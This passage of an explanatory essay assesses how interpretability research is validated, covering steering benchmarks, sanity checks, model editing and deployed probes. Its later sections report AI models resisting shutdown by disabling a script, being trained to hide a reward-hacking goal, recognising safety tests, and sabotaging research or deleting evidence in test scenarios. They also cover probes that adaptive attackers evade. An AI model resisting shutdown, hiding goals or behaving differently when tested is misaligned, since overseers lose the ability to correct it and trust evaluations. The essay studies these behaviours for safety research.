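An answer with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. If any mark is 0, the answer scores 0, so a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the instruction also scores 0. This rule matters because stronger steering makes a model worse at following instructions. For each steering method, Wu and colleagues chose the best strength on half the instructions and reported scores on the other half.

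| Method | How it works | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Another model writes a prompt that asks for the concept | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Fine-tuning that learns a small change to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | Changes all the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Fine-tuning that adds a small set of new weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction from labelled examples, both to detect the concept and to produce it | 0.543 |
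| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between texts with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE | Adds the direction of the feature with the concept's name | 0.165 |

Even the difference in means, the simple method from section 1, beat the SAEs. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the same paper, was the only steering method that came near fine-tuning. Prompting's score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller Gemma model to 1.07 on the larger one, while SAE steering's stayed about the same. If this continues, steering will look even worse compared with prompting on the much larger models people now use.

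Methods that read activations did better at detecting concepts in text. The difference in means had an average AUC of 0.942 and an ordinary probe 0.940, slightly ahead of asking a language model (0.929). SAEs scored 0.695 when the researchers relied on the features' names, and 0.917 when they used labelled examples to pick the best feature. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. As with the biographies, methods could do well on much of the test by spotting words, without understanding concepts.

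A language model wrote the names of the features, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such names tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They attribute the SAEs' poor scores at least partly to this.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested that explanation. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums that users had tagged with topics such as "baseball", and looked for SAE features that were active in posts with a given tag and inactive in the rest. They used the 50 best matches to steer the larger Gemma. On several forums, this scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but prompting still scored higher.

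Jørgensen and Hansen call this a partial rebuttal, which seems right. Bad names clearly accounted for much of the SAEs' failure. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched a tag, while Wu and colleagues' other methods had to produce whichever concept they were given. The LoRA scores also come from the original 500 concepts, not the forum tags. LoRA was the weakest kind of fine-tuning on the larger model, at about 0.6. So somebody can now use an SAE to make a model talk about baseball, but still has no reason to prefer that to prompting the model.

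They also suggest that prompting is an unfair baseline because developers train these models to follow prompts. That objection is fair if the aim is to learn whether SAE features are real, but it shouldn't matter to a user, who benefits from that training without any extra work. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe feature steering as controlled damage to a model and doubt that it is much use in a finished product, though they think it helps researchers check what a feature does.

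### Why a model resisted shutdown

Researchers sometimes need to explain a model's behaviour rather than control it, and interpretability seems suited to this. Google DeepMind's team investigated a case where Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist shutdown. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and it had been warned that asking for the next problem would shut it down before it had finished them all. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which was stored on the same computer, even when its instructions included "please let us shut you down".

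This could have been a sign of self-preservation. The team considered examining the model's activations, but that takes a lot of resources with such a large model, so they began by reading the reasoning it wrote before acting. The model seemed confused by its instructions to both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. It couldn't do both, and it sometimes put the maths first. The team then changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority over everything else. After that the model always complied, and the team ended the investigation without examining its activations.

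The changed prompt is stronger evidence than the model's written reasoning, which may not reflect why the model acts. It doesn't rule out every alternative, because a model with a weak preference for carrying on might also obey a sufficiently firm order. But the investigation was enough for someone deciding what to do about the behaviour, since it produced an easy fix and showed that it worked. The fix may not work for every model. Another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally still resisted after the same clarification, and the DeepMind team couldn't examine those models because OpenAI keeps their weights private.

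This doesn't count as a success for interpretability on the narrow view from section 2. The DeepMind team doesn't mind, and advises researchers to try prompting, reading the model's reasoning, steering, and probing before more elaborate methods, even on problems they chose because they thought only interpretability could solve them.

### When ordinary training should win

Marks argues that ordinary machine learning will probably fix a problem at least as well as interpretability can if people can easily bring the problem out and recognise it from the model's inputs and outputs. In Marks's words, "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." Engineers collect inputs, label the outputs as good or bad (or write a program that does), and train the model until the bad ones become rare.

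GPT-4o's sycophancy fits this rule, because people noticed it in conversation and OpenAI corrected it through training and instructions. The comparisons in this section also fit, because anyone can see whether an answer mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and it's easy to collect labelled examples of harmful requests. But Marks stated the rule after those results came out, so they don't count as tests of it.

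Marks expects interpretability to have an advantage when something blocks the ordinary approach, and describes two such obstacles.

Simpler methods can fail when the data they need is missing. Suppose every X-ray of a patient with pneumonia comes from one hospital and every healthy X-ray from another. A classifier could learn to recognise the hospital, and fixing this with better data might mean moving sick patients between hospitals. A more worrying example is a model that behaves well until it is certain it has a real chance to escape human control. Its developers can fake such a chance, but the model may notice the fakes, in which case no test they can build would distinguish it from a safe model. The two models might still differ internally, because only the unsafe one would be considering whether it was being tested.

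The other obstacle is that people may be unable to judge the behaviour even when they see it. A model might cheat on a coding task too subtly for reviewers to catch. If the model represents that it is cheating, a good enough lie detector could check the statement "this code contains no cheating" against that representation. Marks is critical of existing work on this. In every case Marks knows of where researchers trained a classifier to sort true statements from false ones, asking the model with a well-written prompt would have been a very strong competitor.

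So far there is more argument than evidence for this advantage. In one experiment that Marks helped run, some researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others tried to discover it. Interpretability methods could reveal the goal, but so could some methods that used only the model's behaviour, and searching the training data by meaning also worked well. The DeepMind team found that the best way to extract a secret from a model was to begin its answer for it, with words like "My secret plan is", and let it continue. Marks expects such tricks to work less well on more capable models, which is plausible but hard to test now.

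It is also unclear how often the obstacles arise in practice. One reader asked Marks whether missing data would be a problem for a company that put as much effort into creating data as it would otherwise put into interpretability. Marks advises people outside research to try getting better data first. For the X-rays, that might just mean buying some from a third hospital.

### Objections to these contests

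Marks thinks that interpretability researchers have often chosen the wrong tasks, and that Google DeepMind's probing experiment is an example. Even an SAE that split a model's activations perfectly into concepts people understand might not have produced a better detector. According to Marks, the team really tested whether classifiers work better on unfamiliar data when they rely on only a few concepts, and there was never a strong reason to think so. A fairer test would have let people use their understanding to choose the classifier's features, as SHIFT does.

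Neel Nanda, one of Smith's co-authors, replied that the team cares about detecting harmful intent, so failing at it counts against SAEs whatever the cause. He would have been content if SAEs had come a close second. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAEs hadn't found the right concept, either because they were poor SAEs or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent. Smith and colleagues were less sure in their original write-up, where they said that, looking back, they no longer knew whether even the best possible SAE should have won.

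Marks and Nanda are partly drawing different conclusions from the same result. A company that needs a detector should use the ordinary probe, and Marks's arguments don't change that. But the experiment provides much less evidence about whether SAEs find the concepts a model uses.

Another defence of SAEs is that they are useful for discovery. An ordinary probe needs labelled examples, so researchers must already know what to look for. An SAE produces a list of features without labels, and some may be unexpected, like the question marks. Nanda considers this the best use for SAEs, and the DeepMind team says they revealed that models represent whether they have any information about a particular person. Marks is less enthusiastic and attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems nobody anticipated.

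Methods for discovery are hard to compare, because doing so requires knowing what people would have noticed without them. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have spotted the question marks with ordinary probes alone, but thought that reading through the data might have been enough. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes another way, which is to run an ordinary probe over a large amount of general text and read the passages that activate it most strongly. A better experiment would give one group of people an SAE and another group simpler tools and the same amount of time, then count the planted errors each group found.

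A more general objection is that comparing everything with simpler methods distorts research. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), a blog post by yogesh, distinguishes two scoreboards, one for what people have learned about a model and one for whether some measure has improved. A method can do well on one and badly on the other. If researchers try to keep both, yogesh expects them to end up relying on the second, because it is easier to read. Interpretability researchers would then do the extra work of studying activations, compete against people who don't, and drop any line of work that loses, even if it was teaching them something. yogesh would rather they commit either to understanding models or to improving the measure.

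This could easily happen, especially if funders and conferences reward wins. Marks proposed the contest for a somewhat different purpose, to check whether an insight is real, and accepts toy problems and artificial limits for that reason. The circuit for "not" in the hotel network could be entirely correct and still be less useful than collecting 2,000 more reviews. That would give a hotel manager a good reason to collect the reviews, but it wouldn't be evidence against the circuit.

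yogesh's main example is also a poor fit for the argument. In May 2026, Anthropic described natural language autoencoders, which train Claude to translate its own activations into readable text. Anthropic warned that the translation could describe things that the activations don't contain. yogesh concludes that the method may fail on both scoreboards, since nobody can trace the text back to a particular part of the activations and a safety team might act on something the translator made up. But a contest with simpler methods didn't cause that weakness. Researchers could measure it by translating activations whose contents they already know, and by checking whether a translator that sees only the original prompt does just as well.

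## Check that the understanding produced the gain

A mistaken insight can still work when somebody uses it, though Marks expects it to fail. A method can beat every simpler alternative for reasons unrelated to the explanation that inspired it. An explanation can also look convincing but contain almost no information about the model, and people may not notice until they try the same analysis on a network that has learned nothing.

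### Explanations of untrained networks

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, marking the pixels that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. For a picture of a bird, these might be the outline, the eye and the beak. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested such maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random numbers and generating the maps again.

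They explain the idea with a two-input model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A common explanation of a model's output is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Here the gradient is (w₁, w₂). If the weights are 5 and 0.1, the first input matters far more than the second. Replacing these with random weights, such as −0.3 and 2, changes the explanation, as it should. An explanation that stays the same when the weights change can't contain much information about what the network learned.

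Some popular methods failed. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes two of them, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, as essentially edge detectors, which outline the bird whatever the network has learned. Maps that multiply the gradient by the picture also kept showing the bird, presumably because the picture is part of the product. Maps of the plain gradient and of a smoothed version of it changed a lot, so those methods passed.

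Passing the test is only a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier, and its maps do change with the weights.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many small regions separately without correcting for the number of tests. With the usual 5% threshold, about 50 in every 1,000 regions will look significant even if none of them responds.

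*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for an older language model, BERT, with random weights. When the researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe did better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but it isn't enough in harder cases. The paper also cites other teams that obtained seemingly interpretable SAE features, and even circuits, from random networks.

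A probe can predict a review's sentiment from an untrained network because the network still receives the review. The network's random weights turn the word "dirty" into a particular pattern of numbers, and the probe can learn that this pattern usually comes with a bad review, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

The paper therefore proposes comparing a trained network with random ones, instead of with chance:

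1. Choose a measure of how well the explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network.
2. Make B copies of the network with random weights and repeat the whole analysis on each.
3. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If there are k of them, p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With only 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test doesn't have to take much compute.

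The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. In telling positive film reviews from negative ones, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In identifying parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

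The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160M. This time the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each word at the start of the network, and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network.

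BERT may still have information about sentiment and grammar despite these results, but much of that information is already in the words. Someone who says that a network computes sentiment therefore needs to show how much the trained network adds, and a comparison with guessing greatly exaggerates that amount. The choice of random network also matters, because randomising everything tests whether training made any difference, while keeping the embeddings tests what the later layers contribute.

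An explanation can beat every random network and still be only one of several that fit. Suppose two components of the hotel network respond to "not", and the network reverses its verdict if either is active. Researchers who switch off the second component find that the network still handles "not clean" correctly, so they conclude that the first is the circuit. Another team could switch off the first and conclude that the second is the circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because each has one component.

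The paper works through a similar example and shows how to settle the disagreement. If researchers force the first component to be active while the network reads "clean", the verdict reverses, which an explanation based only on the second component would not predict. Forcing the second component to be active likewise refutes the explanation based only on the first. Only an explanation that includes both components predicts both results. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the rival explanations.

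### Finding a fact and changing it

The language model GPT-2 XL completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, wanted to know which parts of the model supply this fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. Run it normally and record the activations.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably get the answer wrong.
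3. Run the noisy version again, but restore the original activations at one word and one layer.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that one place contributes. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 activations at the end of the subject's name recovered 8.7 of those points. Much of this effect came from the layers that Geva and co-workers had described as a key-value memory.

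Meng and colleagues then edited one of these layers as if it were such a memory. In that case, the layer's weights W should turn a key k, representing the Space Needle, into a value that contains what the model knows about it. Their method, ROME, finds a new value v that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W so that Wk = v, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

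"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on 7,500 false facts. The table shows how often the model preferred the new answer to the old one, and how often it still gave the right answer about similar subjects.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Prefers it when the prompt is reworded | Still right about similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
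| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one example, ROME was used to insert the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model called Curie a physician and still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer. Millikan wasn't an astronomer, but the model had made that mistake before the edit. Two other editing methods made the model describe Millikan as a medical scientist too.

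Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer. Edits to the middle layers carried over best to reworded prompts, and causal tracing had found the largest average effects in those layers too. The researchers took this match as evidence that they understood both where and how the model stores facts.

### Does it help to know where a fact is?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the connection one fact at a time in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tracing 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. ROME and its successor, MEMIT, normally edit somewhere in layers 4 to 9, but many of the facts seemed to be elsewhere, such as in layers 16 to 20.

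Editing layer 6 did not work better for facts with stronger traces there. The correlation was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. If tracing shows where to edit, the correlation should be positive. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures are a little misleading by themselves. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there wasn't much variation to explain, and the last layer probably accounts for a lot of it. But they found much the same with other measures of success and other editing methods. They also tried tasks that should have suited tracing better, such as erasing a fact. The best result came from training the model to give the right answer despite a noisy prompt, which is almost what tracing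 does, but even then tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation. All these results come from short English prompts and models that are small by current standards.

The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle layers could hold any fact. If so, someone can override an old fact by writing a new one into one layer, without knowing where the old one was stored. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with drawing attention to the end of the subject's name, where ROME works better on average. But finding where a particular fact is stored doesn't seem to help anyone choose which layer to edit.

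Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with steering. An earlier team had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads (components that move information between words), then steered them to make the model's answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with Alpaca-7B and compared the chosen heads with 16 random sets of 16 heads. Steering the chosen heads worked much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that they have something special to do with truthfulness.

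Then Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. Editing the chosen heads now worked about as well as tuning the whole model for truthfulness, but editing random heads often did too. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and five were each just as effective. None of the five had stood out in the probing. The first comparison may have misled them because the simple steering method relied on the same activations as the probes, so its direction may have been noisy at heads where the probes did badly.

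According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), ROME's edits did much worse on synonyms and on reversed versions of a fact, and looked more like changes to "brittle patterns of token expression" than to knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged that changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

### What remains of a favourite example

Orgad and colleagues cite Meng and colleagues' model editing as an example of work that is both concrete and well validated. Much of that judgement still holds. ROME outperformed fine-tuning in Meng and colleagues' tests, and they derived the formula for the edit from the idea that a layer acts as a memory. Orgad and colleagues' definition doesn't require every part of an insight to be true. Their high rating for validation is more doubtful, because Meng and colleagues built ROME to test a hypothesis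 about how models store facts, not as a practical tool. ROME changes only one fact at a time, although MEMIT can change many.

Using the success as evidence for the explanation is harder to defend. Orgad and colleagues say, much as Marks does, that applications provide evidence that an insight reflects how the model really behaves. But by Hase and colleagues' main measure, ROME would have worked nearly as well if tracing had pointed to a different layer, so its success doesn't show that tracing found the right location. A successful application supports only the parts of an explanation that it depends on. For ROME, those parts probably include the key-value idea but not the location of any particular fact.

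It's also unclear whether causal tracing changed what anyone did, since an engineer could have found a good layer by trying each one. But *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that ROME and the methods derived from it rely on causal tracing to locate facts.

### Who gets the credit for probes

Companies now use probes to monitor some of the largest models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to deploy probes to detect people asking Gemini for help with cyberattacks. In the paper's tests, the best probes were about as accurate as a language model that judged each request, and they cost a tiny fraction as much to run because Gemini has to calculate its activations anyway.

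In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) built a system in which a probe checks every exchange with Claude and sends suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Both teams got their best results by combining probes with language models. But Google DeepMind's probes did little to stop attackers who adapted to them, and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists models that try to evade monitoring as an open problem.

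A sceptic could say that none of this required anyone to understand Gemini or Claude. Anthropic's probe worked best when it read every layer, so nobody had to find out where Claude represents harmful requests. Google DeepMind used an AI system, AlphaEvolve, to search for better probe designs.

Kramár and colleagues had to work out why probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. If a probe averages its scores over 10,000 words, 20 suspicious words barely change the result, so one of their new designs uses the highest scores instead. But this taught them about the probe rather than about Gemini. On the narrow view of interpretability, which Marks shares, these probes are ordinary machine learning with good inputs.

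On the other hand, interpretability researchers spent years using probes to study what networks represent, and they showed that a very simple classifier can often read a concept from a network's activations. That finding is about models, and it is a good reason to try building a monitor this way. If the companies wouldn't have tried it without that finding, interpretability gets the credit under Orgad and colleagues' definition.

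Cunningham and colleagues provide some further evidence for this side. They compared their probe with two classifiers that read the text of an exchange. The two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than the probe's scores agreed with the better text classifier's, even though all three were trained on similar data. This suggests that the activations provide information that the text classifiers miss.

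The probe may have helped for a less interesting reason, which is that different kinds of classifiers often make different mistakes. Both text classifiers were fine-tuned language models, while the probe was a different kind of classifier that used another model's activations. To test this explanation, researchers could train a probe on the activations of a second model of Claude's size as it reads the same exchanges. If that probe were just as useful, the benefit wouldn't depend on what Claude itself represents while it answers. Using Claude's own activations would still take less computation.

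The deployed probes are good evidence that a tool from interpretability research is useful, but little evidence that explaining networks is useful. They would be stronger evidence for the value of explanation if researchers used an explanation of what a probe detects to correctly predict which requests it would miss.

### Checks on the explanation

An explanation can reproduce all of a model's outputs and still describe the wrong process. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if its outputs match the model's, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match too. They also set out three conditions, based on earlier work by Harding, that activations must meet before anyone can say that they represent something. For the component of the hotel network that supposedly represents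 "not", the conditions are:

- **Information:** a probe can tell from the component's activations whether the review contains "not".
- **Use:** if researchers remove this information, the network gets worse at judging reviews that contain "not".
- **Misrepresentation:** if researchers copy the component's activations from "The room was not clean" into "The room was clean", the network becomes more likely to treat the second review as negative.

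A probe alone establishes only the first, and even a random network might pass that test. To establish the other two, researchers have to intervene on the component. Orgad and colleagues ask for the same kind of evidence. If someone claims to have found the part of a language model that compares items when sorting a list, they should be able to change that part and make the model swap two particular items.

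Researchers should then try the same intervention on random components of the same kind and calculate a p-value with the formula from the dead salmon paper. If 30 of 99 random components have at least as large an effect as the "not" component, p = 31/100, and there is little reason to single that component out. Wang and Veitch's experiment shows that researchers should tune the random components as much as the chosen one. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that they worked harder on the component they believed in.

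Researchers also need to test whether the network's other abilities survive. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a neuron that supposedly controls the sentiment of a review. Changing it should affect the tone but not the facts. Abilities close to the one that changed are a sensible place to start, because damage is most likely there. Meng and colleagues saw almost no difference in damage between ROME and fine-tuning on an older test that used unrelated facts. When they asked about similar subjects, they found that fine-tuning had done far more harm than ROME.

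Automatic scores can miss damage. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text somewhat less fluent than text from the more limited kind of fine-tuning, although the automatic fluency scores were almost identical. A company that only wants the improvement can skip the checks on the explanation, but it still needs to look for damage like this.

These checks don't directly measure how much the explanation contributed to a gain. To measure that, researchers can repeat the work without the explanation and keep everything else the same. Suppose the hotel chain retrains its network on the 2,000 reviews suggested by the "not" circuit and sees fewer mistakes. It could then retrain another copy of the original network on 2,000 reviews chosen by someone who has seen the network's mistakes but not the circuit. If that copy improves just as much, the chain could have achieved the same gain without the circuit.

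## Test on a stand-in problem and check that it tracks the real one

The hotel chain can retrain its network and count the mistakes within days, but someone who wants to catch a far more capable AI deceiving its developers can't test their method on that AI, because it doesn't exist yet. They have to test the method on something available now and argue that the result will carry over.

### From a distant goal to a measurable task

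Nanda's team at Google DeepMind wants artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to go well for the world. Nobody can measure progress towards that directly, so the team works backwards to something it can measure. One of its examples goes like this:

- **Why it would help:** people need to be able to test whether future models behave well.
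- **The goal, or "North Star":** stop models from acting differently when somebody tests them.
- **The proxy task:** find a model that does this today, and suppress the behaviour.

Before starting, researchers should ask whether success on the proxy task would make them believe they had come closer to the goal. If it wouldn't, they need a different task.

Suppose they think a new method has a 20% chance of working on future models. They guess that a method that will work then has an 80% chance of passing today's test, and that a method that won't has a 20% chance. By Bayes' rule, a pass raises their estimate to

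(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 50%

If methods that won't work later pass today's test 70% of the time, a pass raises a method's estimated chance of working later to only 22%, so the test is hardly worth running. Nobody knows these probabilities, but even rough guesses can rule out a task that almost any method would pass.

The team acknowledges that its proxy tasks closely resemble Marks's downstream tasks. It adds the North Star because an insight can be true but unimportant.

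Researchers can add artificial restrictions to a proxy task to make it more like the future problem. For example, people may be unable to judge the outputs of a superhuman AI, so researchers could forbid themselves from reading a current model's outputs and show them only to a weaker model. In some cases the team thinks it's better to wait. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and detecting deception in that reasoning could be extremely important, but nobody knows enough about such models to build a good proxy.

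### Why the team changed direction

The team stopped aiming for near-complete reverse engineering partly out of disappointment. In the first half of 2024, it improved its SAEs on a standard measure of how closely they reproduce a model's activations with a given number of active features. Perfect reproduction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much a slightly smaller error helped. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he didn't learn much in those months, and learned more once the team used SAEs for practical tasks such as detecting harmful requests.

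Other obstacles also look hard to overcome. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones miss, so what SAEs leave out isn't just noise. Networks often compensate when somebody switches off a component, which makes it hard to tell what the component normally does. The newest models also work through long tasks with tools, and a full account of their behaviour would have to cover those tasks. The podcaster Robert Wiblin, introducing an earlier interview, described Nanda as warning that the field's most ambitious vision was "probably dead".

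Meanwhile, models have become more useful to study. Researchers had speculated for years that a model might recognise a test and behave differently because of it, but before 2025 they had seen only minor signs of this. Researchers have also become better at training models to have a particular flaw, which gives them cases where they know the right answer. They call these models "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study.

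The team also thinks AGI could arrive within two to five years and particularly values work that would pay off by then. But it would want regular feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it expects research with feedback to progress faster.

These reasons are better grounds for changing emphasis than for giving up on reverse engineering. Much of the disappointing evidence concerns SAEs and similar tools, which researchers have studied for only a few years. The team calls reverse engineering one bet among several and asks people to judge it by what it achieves on tasks.

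### Finding a goal that someone has hidden

A safety team would like to know whether a model has goals that its developers didn't intend. Researchers can test methods for finding such goals by planting one in a model and asking other people to find it, as Marks and co-workers did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Their model's goal was to get high scores from its reward model, the automated system that rates answers during training, even by exploiting that system's mistakes.

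The model first learned from invented documents that such judges have odd preferences, including one for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained it to exploit some of these preferences, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. They also trained it not to admit what it was doing.

Four teams looked for anything worrying about the model, without knowing what the goal was or how the researchers had trained it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the goal. The successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to make the model reveal the goal, and searches through the training data.

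The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so it's hard to say which kind of access mattered. A team with the weights but no data would have been more informative. Google DeepMind's researchers admire the experiment but point out that a small part of the data consisted of obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions amounted to an elaborate search by meaning. If a model picks up a goal by accident, there may be no documents that describe it.

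*AuditBench* (2026) used a much larger version of the game, with an AI agent in place of the human teams. Researchers planted 14 behaviours, using two training methods and two levels of adversarial training, which gave them 56 models. They changed only the agent's tools, so they could measure how much each one helped. The agent did best with tools that helped it question the model without reading its activations.

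That ranking may depend on how researchers plant the behaviour. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an agent had 15 turns to find the bias in each of a set of medical models, and looking at an interpretability tool's output used up two of them. The more often a model stated its bias, the better the agent did by questioning alone (correlation 0.79). A benchmark full of models that often state their biases will therefore make questioning look effective, but it provides much less evidence about a model that never mentions its goal, the case where reading activations ought to help most.

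Better tools may not be enough either. *How to train your model organism* cites earlier evidence that a tool can produce informative output without helping the agent find the behaviour. Guo and colleagues' simulated auditors had the same problem with SAE features.

### An audit that found no misbehaviour

Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it on 100 invented scenarios designed to get a model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence. An earlier model, Sonnet 4, had done so about 11% of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 never did. But Sonnet 4.5 also said the situation looked like a test in more than 80% of cases, according to the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the report released with the model.

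To find out how much this mattered, the researchers steered the model away from recognising tests. They built one direction from the difference between its activations on two sentences, one describing the assistant as being tested and the other describing it as talking with a user. They also tried other pairs of sentences, and SAE features that seemed related to tests.

Every direction made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, at most 8–9% of the time, though most gave rates between 0% and 5%. Google DeepMind's post gives the result as "roughly 8%", which is the top of the range and not a typical figure. Two other sets of tests gave smaller effects:

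| Test | Said it looked like a test | Misbehaved | Misbehaved with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 4 had sabotaged research in over 40% of cases, so even the steered Sonnet 4.5 did far better. Anthropic also steered an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more than the final one and sometimes more than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the improvement, but that later training had also made the model behave better for other reasons. Zvi agrees in *Claude Sonnet 4.5* that recognition probably isn't the main explanation. The model also improved in situations that could easily come up in ordinary use, where it had no way to know it was being tested.

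Nanda's team sees the case as evidence that a crude method can do a lot. A direction from a single pair of prompts worked best, SAEs did no better, and nobody needed a detailed account of how Sonnet recognises a test. More realistic tests, the obvious alternative, are hard to write, partly because the model can detect text written by an AI.

### Whether steering revealed the behaviour or caused it

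Interfering with a model's activations could make it misbehave even if it would never do so in real use. Anthropic checked for this by steering with ten random SAE features, and none of them caused misbehaviour. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic matched the random features in strength to the other SAE features. The check is therefore less convincing for the directions from pairs of sentences, which varied in strength and include the one that Google DeepMind considers the best.

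A direction that represents the recognition of tests might also partly represent ethical behaviour, and subtracting it would then make the model less ethical. Anthropic thinks such an overlap is unlikely because the sentences don't mention good or bad behaviour.

In a separate set of audits, some of the most notable effects came from suppressing a feature for "fake or suspicious content". In one case, a model managing a mine learned that the mine was poisoning villagers' water but still prioritized production. A model made less suspicious of its surroundings may also become less suspicious of harmful instructions. That would fit Anthropic's observation that the steered model mostly went along with bad instructions and leading scenarios, and didn't pursue bad goals of its own.

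The results also depend on how researchers choose what to try. Nanda's team thinks researchers should aim only to suppress the recognition of tests, not search for directions that increase misbehaviour, so that the rate of misbehaviour remains a fair measurement. Anthropic may have come close to breaking this rule, because it tuned the steering strength to get the largest observable effects without badly degrading the model's text. Because 8–9% was the highest of several results, luck probably raised it a little.

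Even without these problems, the tests wouldn't establish the true rate of misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in none of 100 scenarios could still do so in about 3% of similar ones, and if it misbehaves in 8, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. More importantly, how often a model misbehaves in real use depends on how often it encounters situations that prompt misbehaviour, which contrived scenarios can't measure. Anthropic accepts that even a perfect understanding of behaviour in contrived tests wouldn't be enough.

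Model organisms could at least help check the steering. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes training models to act differently during evaluations. If researchers already know how such a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, they can see whether steering brings out that behaviour.

### Models that notice tests more often

Anthropic didn't publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on one group of tests that tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted by Willison, the model had often said it recognised the tests, so the company didn't trust them to show what it would do in real situations.

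Other companies' models now have the same problem. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to recognizing them nearly as often as American models do.

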